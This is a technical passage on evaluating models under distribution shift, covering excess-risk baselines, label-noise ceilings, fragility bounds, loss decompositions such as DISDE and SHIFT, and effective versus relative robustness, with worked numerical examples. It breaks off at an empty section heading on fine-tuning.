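A bad model can look optimal if it is compared only with a narrow class of models. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², without noise, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data and between −1 and 1 in the shifted data. The best straight line for the training data is y = x − 1/6, which has a mean squared error of 0.006 there and 0.672 on the shifted data. The best straight line for the shifted data is y = 1/3, with an error of 0.089. On the shifted data, the original line's excess risk is 0.583 compared with other straight lines and 0.672 compared with all curves. The line y = 1/3 has no excess risk compared with other straight lines, even though it ignores the input.

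*Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) uses the best linear model on the shifted data as its baseline, even when the true relationship is curved. This baseline makes sense for comparing ways to train a linear model, but it can't show that a linear model was the wrong choice.

Zero excess risk may also be out of reach because the training data contain too little information. Lei and colleagues work out the lowest excess risk that a training method can guarantee in linear regression when the relationship itself does not change. In the simplest case, where the inputs vary along the same directions in both distributions and the true coefficients may be arbitrarily large, it is

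lowest guaranteed excess risk = (σ²/n) · Σ tᵢ/sᵢ

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the noise variance, and sᵢ and tᵢ are the mean squared values of the inputs along direction i in the training and shifted data. With n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and two inputs that both have s = t = 1, the result is 0.002. If one of the inputs barely varies in training (s = 0.01) but varies normally after the shift, the result is 0.101, about fifty times as high. If a developer's model has an excess risk of 0.11 in the second case, a better training method can lower it only slightly, but more varied data can lower it a lot.

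The formula covers methods whose estimates depend linearly on the training labels, as in most standard regression methods. Lei and colleagues prove that in this case no other method can guarantee less than 80% of the value the formula gives. So restricting the training method hardly matters here, unlike the restriction to straight lines in the curve example, which mattered a great deal.

### Training a comparison model on the shifted data

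For images or text, nobody can calculate the lowest achievable loss. The practical substitute is a second model trained wholly or partly on shifted data, as in the earlier satellite-image comparison. Koh and colleagues describe three main ways to obtain a comparison score for their WILDS benchmark:

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | What it controls for | Cost or weakness | WILDS datasets |
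|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Shifted | Shifted | Difficulty of the test data | Needs as much labelled shifted data as the original training set | None |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and shifted | Shifted | Difficulty of the test data | Needs some labelled shifted data, and may underestimate the best result | RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW, PovertyMap |
| Train-to-train | Original | Original | Differences between models, since one model takes both tests | Difficulty may differ between the test sets | iWildCam, Camelyon17, Py150 |

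(For online comments and product reviews, they compare the average result with the result for the worst-served groups. For molecules, they compare the official split with a random one.)

Only the comparisons that test on shifted data estimate excess risk. A train-to-train comparison gives the raw gap. For three datasets Koh and colleagues ran both kinds, which shows how far apart the answers can be:

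| Dataset | Train-to-train: ID and OOD accuracy (%) | Drop | Mixed-to-test: accuracy with and without shifted training data (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours, new hospital) | 93.2, 70.3 | 22.9 | 82.9, 71.0 | 11.9 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads, new continents) | 77.1, 51.2 | 25.9 | 63.3, 49.6 | 13.7 |
| RxRx1 (cell images, new experiments) | 35.9, 29.9 | 6.0 | 39.8, 29.9 | 9.9 |

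For Camelyon17, the mixed training set contained only one of the new hospital's ten tissue slides, which made up less than 2% of the training images. Adding this slide raised accuracy on the other nine by about 12 points, so at least that much of the loss seems avoidable. More slides would probably have helped more, so the 11-point difference between the two drops does not measure how much harder the new hospital's images are. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over ten training runs.

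The wheat experiment used more of the shifted data. Koh and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the European training images with half of the test images from North America and Australia, and tested on the other half. The drop measured against this model was still only about half of the raw gap. Some of the wheat photographs are probably harder in themselves, although a model trained entirely on local images might have done better than the 63.3% this one reached.

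On RxRx1, the raw gap understates the effect of the shift. The ID test set contains a slightly higher share of a rare cell type on which the model does badly, which lowers ID accuracy. So a raw gap can be too small as well as too large.

Results for individual wheat fields show why the baseline matters for deciding what to fix. At one site in Arizona, the model trained in Europe had an accuracy of 16.0%, and the model with local training data reached 34.7%. In one set of images from Kansas, the same comparison gave 48.9% and 73.3%. Training on local images therefore recovers more accuracy in Kansas (24 points) than in Arizona (19 points), even though raw accuracy makes Arizona look like by far the bigger problem. Koh and colleagues explain that the Arizona photographs have strong contrast and that leaves hide some of the wheat heads, so the images are difficult even for a model trained on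 data from the site.

Another advantage of mixed-to-test comparisons is that they check whether one model can do well on both distributions. A test-to-test comparison might instead produce a specialist like model J, which sets a standard no general model can meet.

A trained model's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy, so these estimates of excess risk tend to be too low. The size of the underestimate depends partly on what information the comparison model may use. On RxRx1, mixed training reached 39.8% accuracy, but the winners of an earlier public competition on the original version of the dataset achieved almost perfect accuracy on the new experiments. They had larger images with six colour channels instead of three, labels for some control samples in each new experiment, and knowledge of how the laboratory had arranged its samples. A comparison class therefore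 has to specify the permitted inputs as well as the type of model.

### Probes that work separately but not across datasets

Test-to-test comparisons are feasible when the model is small and labels are easy to obtain. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* on uncertainty probes, small models that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is reliable. They trained more than 2,000 probes, keeping the amount of training data constant while making it less and less similar to the test data.

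Their score measures how well a probe sorts good answers from bad ones. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for the order an oracle would produce if it knew the quality of every answer. Here are the results for one of the stronger probes, applied to the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test data | 0.63 | 0.32 |
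| Many other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The top row shows that the same kind of probe works when it learns from the right dataset. At least for short answers, then, the activations carry usable information about reliability on the test data, and the low scores in the lower rows are not due to a lack of it. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another.

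The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. For long answers, a probe trained on a single different task scores 0.96 below the oracle, but only 0.28 below the same kind of probe trained on the right data. Most of the 0.96 gap is therefore not due to the shift. For short answers, the gaps are 0.68 and 0.31.

Success on each dataset separately does not prove that one probe could handle all of them. A mixed-to-test comparison would show whether one can. For short answers, a simpler option for now is the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. It scores 0.57 with no probe training, which is better than this probe on every shifted test and only 0.06 below the probe trained on the right dataset.

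### Human accuracy as a ceiling

When there is no shifted training data, people can serve as a baseline if they do the same task under the same rules as the model. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) measured the accuracy of five people on 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The five, who all co-wrote the paper, had trained on other ImageNet images and could consult a labelling guide and 100 example photographs of each class. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

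| | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |

FixRes is 1.8 points below the best person on ImageNet and 7.1 points below on ImageNetV2. It scores higher than person A on ImageNet but lower on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues base their view that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap between the two test sets on this experiment.

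The models that Shankar and colleagues tested still lost 5 to 8 points when any valid label counted as correct. This limits how much of the drop can be due to images with several valid labels, which Anzaku and colleagues argue explain a substantial part of it.

The human results show that high accuracy on both test sets is possible, but not that a network trained only on ImageNet can achieve it, since people have a lifetime of experience with objects and spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. The participants also helped decide which labels were valid, although they could not see which predictions were their own during the review.

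Nor is human accuracy a true ceiling. Shankar and colleagues warn against treating it as one, and models soon overtook the best person on part of the task. *When does dough become a bagel?* compares newer models with that person on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, using updated labels. The comparison in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) includes ViT-3B, a large vision transformer:

| | All classes (%) | Animals and other organisms (%) | Objects (%) |
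|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | **97.8** | **97.4** | 98.1 |
| Best person | 97.4 | 95.4 | **99.0** |

If the best person's score were the baseline, ViT-3B would have an excess risk of −0.4 points, but a correctly defined excess risk cannot be negative. A better estimate of the ceiling combines the higher of their scores on each kind of image. About 59% of ImageNet's classes are objects, so the combined score would be about 98.3%. This estimate will also rise if a person or model beats the higher score on either kind of image.

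The overall figure doesn't show that people and models tend to fail on different images. In the original experiment, all the people failed on ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 models failed on 27, mostly of objects, and only two images were in both groups. Human accuracy is therefore a more useful ceiling for objects than for dog breeds, and Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the two separately.

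### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

A perfect classifier disagrees with every wrong label, so its measured accuracy is below 100%. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a classifier that always names the true class could score at most 94%. A model can exceed this limit only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

Suppose a model scores 90% on an ID test set with 2% wrong labels and 80% on an OOD test set with 8% wrong labels. A perfect classifier would score 98% and 92%, so the model falls short by 8 points on the ID test set and 12 on the OOD test set. Of the 10-point raw gap, only 4 points come from this larger shortfall, and the other 6 come from the additional wrong labels in the OOD test set.

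Subtracting the ceiling does not remove the effect of wrong labels completely. In a task with two classes, a model that makes a mistake on a mislabelled example gets credit for it. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random and the model's true error rate is r, then

perfect classifier's measured accuracy − model's measured accuracy = (1 − 2e) · r

A model with a true error rate of 10% falls 10 points short of the ceiling if the labels are clean, but only 8 points short if a tenth of them are wrong. Noisy labels therefore make the model look closer to perfect than it is, even after the correction. If the label errors are random, dividing the shortfall by (1 − 2e) recovers the true error rate. If the errors are concentrated on difficult examples, someone has to check the labels by hand.

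### Limiting the damage from an unknown shift

All of these estimates except Agarwal and Zhang's reweighting need examples or labels from the shifted distribution. The 2023 fragility measure instead limits how fast a model's loss can rise as the data move away from the training data, whatever form the shift takes.

The developer first chooses a reference loss τ, somewhat above the lowest loss achievable on the training data. The fragility k is then the smallest number for which some model satisfies

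loss on P − τ ≤ k · (distance between P and the training data)

for every distribution P. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. A fragility of 0.4 means that the loss exceeds τ by at most 0.4 for each unit of shift.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. The model is a single number x between 0 and 1, and its loss on a data value z is |1 − xz|. In the training data, z is always 1, so ordinary training gives x = 1 and a loss of 0. If the developer accepts a loss of τ = 0.6 on the training data, minimising fragility gives x = 0.4 and k = 0.4.

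| Value of z after the shift | Lowest achievable loss | Excess risk of x = 1 | Excess risk of x = 0.4 | Loss of x = 0.4 | Limit on that loss (0.6 + 0.4 × distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The less fragile model does worse with no shift and with the small shift to 0.5, but much better with the large shift to 4. Its loss never exceeds the limit, though at 4 the limit is three times the actual loss.

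Fragility differs from excess risk because its baseline stays the same for every shift. At z = −1, the less fragile model has a loss of 1.4, which is 0.8 above τ. But no model could get below 1.0 there, so its excess risk is only 0.4. Li and colleagues connect the two measures with a bound that holds with high probability:

excess risk ≤ k · distance + (τ − lowest training loss) + (lowest achievable loss before the shift − lowest achievable loss after it) + sampling error

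The third term, called the environment gap, is negative if the shifted data are inherently harder. It then subtracts from the bound the part of the loss that no model could avoid. At z = −1, the bound is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.4, which equals the model's excess risk.

The fragility measure is most useful for planning, before any shifted data exist. Its numerical value depends on the units of the inputs and the choice of distance, so fragilities from different datasets are not comparable. The developer also has to decide how much extra training loss to accept, and can't do so from the training data alone. Li and colleagues find that minimising fragility can give a better guarantee than distributionally robust optimization if the developer knows the direction of the shift but greatly underestimates its size. Distributionally robust optimization has the better guarantee if the developer knows the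 size but not the direction.

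## Splitting a performance drop into its causes

Excess risk is an estimate of how much of a model's loss is avoidable, but it doesn't show why the loss went up. A hospital's new patients may include a larger share of difficult cases, or the same kinds of patient may now have different outcomes. These changes need different remedies, so it helps to know how much each contributed.

The first kind of change affects the input mix, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. The other affects the label relation, meaning which labels go with a given input. (Researchers call these covariate shift and concept shift.) Let R_ID(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the original label relation, and R_OOD(x) its expected loss under the new one. Then

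OOD loss − ID loss = [average R_ID over OOD inputs − average R_ID over ID inputs] + [average of R_OOD − R_ID over OOD inputs]

The first bracket is the part of the drop due to the change in the input mix, and the second is the part due to the change in how labels relate to inputs. The equation always holds because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. The brackets can be read this way because the model stays the same, so its expected loss on a given input can change only if the labels for that input change.

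### A worked example

Suppose a model faces easy and hard cases:

| | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard cases | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

The total error rises from 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10% to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5%. With the new mix and the old error rates, it would be 17.5%. So 7.5 of the 12.5 percentage points of increase come from the mix and 5 from the changed relation.

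We could also change the relation first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the total error is 12%, and the split looks quite different:

| | Due to the mix (points) | Due to the relation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 7.5 | 5 |
| Relation changes first | 10.5 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 9 | 3.5 |

The two orders attribute 3 points of the drop to different causes. Those points exist only because both changes happened together. In every hundred cases, 30 more are hard, and each of those is 10 points more likely to go wrong. Neither order is more correct than the other. Averaging over the orders gives the Shapley value from game theory, which is a fair compromise but no closer to a true answer. A report should therefore state the order it used and compare models only on splits that use the same order.

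The example also assumes that all hard cases are alike. If "hard" covers both dim and blurred photographs, and the blurred ones are harder and have become more common, the error on hard cases rises even though the relation between photographs and labels hasn't changed. A split based on broad groups attributes this rise to a change in that relation.

### DISDE: comparing losses on shared inputs

The identity needs R_ID for every OOD input, including inputs that never occur in the ID data. Nobody can observe the original label relation for those. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this with a method called DISDE, which compares the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the ID and OOD data, the shared distribution is

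s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is small wherever either density is small. There is no need to estimate the densities themselves, because an ordinary classifier can supply the weights:

1. Pool the inputs from both datasets, and train a classifier to predict which dataset each one came from. Let π(x) be its estimated probability that x is from the OOD data.
2. If the datasets are equally large, give each ID example the weight π(x) and each OOD example the weight 1 − π(x). If a share α of the pooled inputs is from the OOD data, divide both weights by (1 − α)·π(x) + α·(1 − π(x)).
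3. Calculate four average losses: ID, weighted ID, weighted OOD and OOD.
4. Subtract each average from the next.

The three differences add up to the whole change in loss:

| Term | Calculation | What a large value suggests | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | Weighted ID − ID | Inputs that were already difficult are now more common | Reweight the training data |
| Changed relation | Weighted OOD − weighted ID | The same inputs now have different labels | Collect new labels or more input variables |
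| Unfamiliar inputs | OOD − weighted OOD | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before | Collect labelled examples of them |

In the worked example, a perfect classifier would give π = 0.385 for easy cases and 0.714 for hard ones. The shared distribution then has 68% easy and 32% hard cases, and the four average errors are 10, 12.9, 16.1 and 22.5%. So harder familiar inputs account for 2.9 points, the changed relation for 3.2 and unfamiliar inputs for 6.4. The relation's part lies between the 2 and 5 points of the earlier splits because the shared distribution lies between the old and new mixes. ("Unfamiliar" is a loose name here, since hard cases did occur before, only less often.)

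### What DISDE found in census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. They also trained models on samples with too many young people, and studied land-use classifiers for satellite images. These are the contributions to each drop in accuracy, in percentage points with standard errors:

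| Shift | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 ± 0.7 | **6.3 ± 1.0** | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Only people up to 25, to the general population | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | **17.2 ± 0.3** |
| Too many people up to 25, to the general population | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 1.0 | **5.2 ± 0.6** |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | **4.6 ± 0.2** |
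| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 ± 0.1 | **5.3 ± 0.4** | 1.5 ± 0.1 |

About three quarters of the drop in Maryland comes from the changed relation. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Whether the relation has changed therefore depends on which inputs were recorded, and a change may only mean that a missing variable is distributed differently in the new place.

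For the model trained only on young people, DISDE correctly points to unfamiliar inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. However, the zero for the changed relation covers only young people, because the training data contain no older people to compare with. If the relation had also changed for older people, DISDE would have counted the resulting drop in accuracy under unfamiliar inputs.

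When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yet most of that drop is also attributed to unfamiliar inputs, for which the table of remedies suggests collecting new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them together and then check directly whether the training data contain enough examples of the difficult kind to reweight.

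The satellite images show how a split can explain why a robustness method failed. DANN trains a network so that its internal features look the same for ID and OOD images. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to those features instead of the raw images. DANN reduced the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the relation term rose from zero to 5.3, and the total drop hardly changed. This is partly by construction, because if the features had exactly the same distribution in both datasets, the input terms would be zero and any remaining drop would have to appear in the relation term. The drop remained because DANN had made the features look alike without making them relate to the labels in the same way in both datasets.

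### Which variables are responsible

A developer who learns that the input mix caused most of a drop still has to find out which inputs were responsible. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) divides the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. The method then changes the distributions in a fixed order: baseline variables first, then the other inputs given the baseline variables, then the labels. This extends the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since the 1970s to explain income gaps.

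Within the parts for the other inputs and the labels, they give each variable a share of the credit. They ask how well a change in that variable alone would explain why performance fell more for some kinds of people than for others, and average its contribution over all combinations with other variables. Two examples had very different causes:

- A model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days had 70% accuracy on general patients and 53% on heart-failure patients. The drop came mainly from the input mix.
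- A model that predicts who has public health insurance had 84% accuracy in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. The drop came mainly from the label relation, and income was by far the most important variable, perhaps because living costs differ.

In the hospital data, the average of nearly every variable had changed significantly, so comparing averages would have helped little. The decomposition attributed most of the drop to two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxic substances and the other to mental and substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish which of the two diagnoses contributed more.

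These shares rest on guesses about what a partial change would look like, such as that a change in one diagnosis carries over to the diagnoses that depend on it. But the method has the advantage that, unlike some alternatives, it doesn't require a full map of cause and effect among the variables. *ShapShift* (2026), which explains changes in a model's predictions through subgroups, also distinguishes earlier methods by whether they require such a map.

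### SHIFT: looking for subgroups with a large drop

An average drop can be small although some people are much worse off. If accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, it may have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and not at all for the others. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a framework called SHIFT to find such cases. (OODSelect, by contrast, looks for examples on which the trend across many models reverses, whereas SHIFT examines the losses of one model.)

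The user first chooses a minimum subgroup size ε and a tolerance τ, for instance 5% of patients and 5 percentage points. SHIFT then applies two tests. For a subgroup A, they concern

mix effect in A = average R_ID over OOD inputs in A − average R_ID over ID inputs in A

relation effect in A = average of R_OOD − R_ID over OOD inputs in A

Each test starts from the hypothesis that the effect is at most τ in every subgroup larger than ε. If the data contradict this hypothesis, at least one subgroup has suffered an unacceptable drop from that cause. Testing the two causes separately matters because they may harm different people. A yes-or-no test needs less data than identifying exactly who is in the affected subgroup.

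If a test finds a problem, SHIFT looks for an explanation that involves only a few variables. For each candidate set, it tests whether a change in those variables alone would account for the drop in every large subgroup, to within τ. It flags the candidates that the data do not contradict. A small sample makes real subgroups harder to detect, but it also leads SHIFT to flag poor explanations, because there is too little evidence against them. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the flagged variables as possibilities for a human expert to check.

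They also remove variables that are unrelated to the loss before testing the input mix, because looking only at a subgroup can create an artificial link between an irrelevant variable and the loss. Similarly, talent and good looks may seem negatively related among film stars if either is enough to become one. In their experiments on real data, the subgroups were interpretable and led to targeted corrections that reduced the performance drop.

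### How noise made ImageNetV2 harder

The best-known dispute over the cause of a drop concerns ImageNetV2. Its makers tried to match ImageNet on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows its class. Engstrom and colleagues argue that noise in this measure made the new images harder.

They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile of coins always lands heads and another pile is fair. We flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that happened to land heads each time. These coins match the rigged ones perfectly on the recorded flips, so only new flips can reveal the difference. Similarly, the original measurements put average selection frequency at 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2, so the datasets appeared well matched. When new workers repeated the measurements, ImageNetV2 scored 4.5 points lower than ImageNet.

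A simple model shows how much the number of workers matters. If the true selection frequencies in both image pools follow beta distributions, then after matching with n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the chosen images has the intended distribution and the rest look like the unfiltered pool. With the illustrative values α = β = 2, ten workers give a share of 71% and forty give 91%. The original data show the same pattern. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

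Their correction is a split like the earlier ones, with selection frequency in the role of the input:

ImageNet accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy = (ImageNet accuracy − adjusted accuracy) + (adjusted accuracy − ImageNetV2 accuracy)

The adjusted accuracy is what a model would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same selection frequencies as ImageNet's. The second bracket is the part due to selection frequency. The first is what remains, and its size depends on how the analysis deals with the noise:

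| Adjustment | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Match the frequencies measured with 40 workers | 5.7 |
| The same, with a standard bias correction (the jackknife) | 4.6 |
| Model the true frequencies behind the noisy ones | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

Even the simplest adjustment, which retains some of the original bias, removes half of the drop, so the main conclusion is fairly secure. The exact figure of 3.6 is less certain because it depends on the assumed shapes of several curves. Engstrom and colleagues think the true remainder may be even smaller, because their model ignores differences between workers and because ImageNet's images have passed two rounds of checking, years apart, while the new images have passed only one.

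The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Shankar and colleagues, a group that includes the makers of ImageNetV2. They tested people and models on the original and new images, and only the models lost much accuracy on the new ones. On objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network fell from 95% to 89%. They conclude that even small distribution shifts are a real problem for neural networks.

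The two results are compatible, because trained people with plenty of time can correctly classify images that crowd workers hesitate over. A developer may want a model to classify those images correctly too, so a drop still matters after its cause is found. But the models' sensitivity to a faithful repeat of the test does not account for all 11.7 points.

Anzaku and colleagues favour another explanation, that more ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels. They also score models on how well they find all the valid labels, giving equal weight to the group of images with one label, the group with two, and so on. On this score the drops are only 0 to 6 points. But some of the reduction may come from the different scoring, and among images with the same number of labels, accuracy was usually still lower on ImageNetV2. We also can't add this effect to the one from selection frequency. The two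 probably overlap, because a cluttered photograph may both have several valid labels and make workers hesitate.

### What a split requires and how it fails

The two datasets' inputs have to overlap. If the classifier in DISDE can almost always tell which dataset an input came from, the shared distribution depends on a few unusual examples. A low effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights, is a warning sign. If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 1 and the others 0.001, the effective sample size is about 12, so the weighted average is about as uncertain as one from 12 examples. Dropping some input variables or using a network's features can increase the overlap, but then the relation term also includes the effects of whatever the analyst left out.

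The weights must also be accurate. After weighting, the ID and OOD inputs should look alike, for example in average age and in the share of each diagnosis. If they don't, the relation term will include some of the effect of the difference in the mix. Feng and colleagues combine density ratios (how much more common an input is in the new data) with a second model that predicts the loss. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it can be small even if neither model is very good. Extreme density ratios remain a problem because they let a few examples dominate the estimate.

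In the method from *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), a poor classifier biases the result in a known direction. One classifier guesses which dataset an example came from using only the input, and another uses both the input and the label. If the relation between input and label is the same in both datasets, seeing the label doesn't help, however different the inputs are. The difference between the classifiers' losses therefore measures how much the relation has changed. A poor input-only classifier makes the change look too large, and a poor input-and-label classifier makes it look too small, in each case by at most that classifier's excess risk. The difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost because of the change.

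Estimating the relation term requires some labelled OOD data. The sample can be much smaller than a training set because it is only used to estimate an average, but its labels must be accurate. If annotators make more mistakes on the new data, those mistakes will look like a change in the relation. Without OOD labels, one can still estimate how the new mix of inputs would affect performance under the old relation, provided the old and new inputs overlap.

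The split is worth doing even when accuracy has barely moved, because a shift toward easier inputs can hide the harm from a changed relation between inputs and labels. DISDE currently works only for average losses and two datasets at a time, so it can't split an F1 score or the loss on the worst-off group.

### Using a split alongside effective robustness

Effective robustness copes with part of the ImageNetV2 problem by itself. If the new images are harder for every model, the reference line is lower and the deviations from it may hardly change. But effective robustness doesn't explain why one model is above the line, and a split can. Suppose model M is the one from the worked example and lies exactly on the line, and model N has the same ID accuracy but spreads its mistakes more evenly:

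| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Error on easy cases (%) | 5 | 7.5 |
| Error on hard cases, before and after the shift (%) | 30, 40 | 20, 30 |
| ID accuracy (%) | 90 | 90 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 77.5 | 81.25 |
| Effective robustness (points) | 0 | **+3.75** |
| Drop due to the mix, changed first (points) | 7.5 | **3.75** |
| Drop due to the relation (points) | 5 | 5 |

N's entire advantage comes from the mix. It makes fewer mistakes than M on hard cases, which are now more common, but the changed relation lowers its accuracy as much as M's. If the next shift changed the relation and left the mix alone, N would lose as much accuracy as M, and this could not be predicted from its effective robustness of +3.75.

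## Judging whether a training change improved robustness

Developers often need to know whether a new training method has made a model more robust. The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the change, and compare the two on shifted data. Taori and colleagues call the difference relative robustness:

relative robustness = OOD accuracy with the change − OOD accuracy without it

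A positive value may only mean that the change produced a better classifier overall. Effective robustness corrects for this, but it can also rise when a change makes a model worse, if OOD accuracy falls by less than the reference line predicts from the drop in ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful robustness method should score above zero on both measures.

Here are the four possible combinations for a model that starts on the invented line from earlier (slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5 on the logit scale):

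| Result of the change | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Expected OOD accuracy (%) | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 0 | |
| More accurate and above the line | 81 | 72 | 69.1 | **+2.9** | **+4.1** |
| Less accurate but above the line | 70 | 62 | 56.5 | +5.5 | −5.9 |
| More accurate but below the line | 88 | 75 | 78.5 | −3.5 | +7.1 |
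| Less accurate and below the line | 78 | 62 | 65.5 | −3.5 | −5.9 |

The model with the highest effective robustness is less accurate than the original on both test sets. The earlier ten-class model that guesses on half of examples is an extreme case. Guessing gave it an effective robustness of +7.9, but its relative robustness is −35.7. The model with 88% ID accuracy is the best to deploy, although its higher OOD accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

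A simple identity links the two measures:

relative robustness = change in expected OOD accuracy + change in effective robustness

The last term is a change because the original model may not lie on the line. If a model's effective robustness falls from +6 to +2 points, it is still above zero, but the training change has reduced it by 4 points. When both models have the same ID accuracy, the expected accuracy cancels out of the identity. Relative robustness then equals the change in effective robustness, and there is no need for a reference line.

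### Adversarial training: above the line but less accurate

In adversarial training, a model learns from images with tiny pixel changes calculated to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested whether this also helps with the small differences between neighbouring video frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, they measured ID accuracy on one frame per video. For OOD accuracy, a model succeeded only if it classified that frame and up to 20 similar frames nearby all correctly.

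The adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness, and the ResNet-50 versions among them averaged +4.3. But the relative robustness of those ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points, so an ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on this test. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies close to the line, adversarial training must have lowered the accuracy the line predicts by about 13 points, and effective robustness made up for only about 4 of them.

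Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of +22.7 there and a relative robustness of +5.7.

The two measures can also rank successful methods differently. These are ResNet-50 models trained on altered images and tested on single frames from YTBB-Robust:

| Training images | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
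| Greyscale | **+6.9** | +1.8 |
| Pixelated | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| JPEG-compressed | +5.4 | **+6.3** |
| With Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |

The greyscale model has the highest effective robustness but the lowest relative robustness. By the identity, its expected accuracy is 6 points below the JPEG model's, which more than cancels its 1.5-point lead in effective robustness. JPEG training is therefore the better choice for these videos.

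### When there is no "same model without the change"

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published this work, objected that the paper doesn't specify which model to use as the baseline for relative robustness. The reviewer asked what to do if the change is a new architecture, since removing it leaves no model to compare with.

Relative robustness depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. A new architecture that scores 70% on ImageNetV2 would have a relative robustness of +26.0 against AlexNet, +3.0 against ResNet-152 and −2.2 against PNASNet, but its effective robustness would be the same in all three cases.

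A developer can compare the new architecture with the model they would otherwise have used, trained on the same data with similar compute. This comparison is practical but still mixes skill with robustness. To isolate robustness, the developer can train smaller or larger versions of the old architecture until one matches the new architecture's ID accuracy. If neither comparison is possible, reporting effective robustness alone is better than picking a convenient baseline.

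### Fine-tuning: the result depends on when training stops

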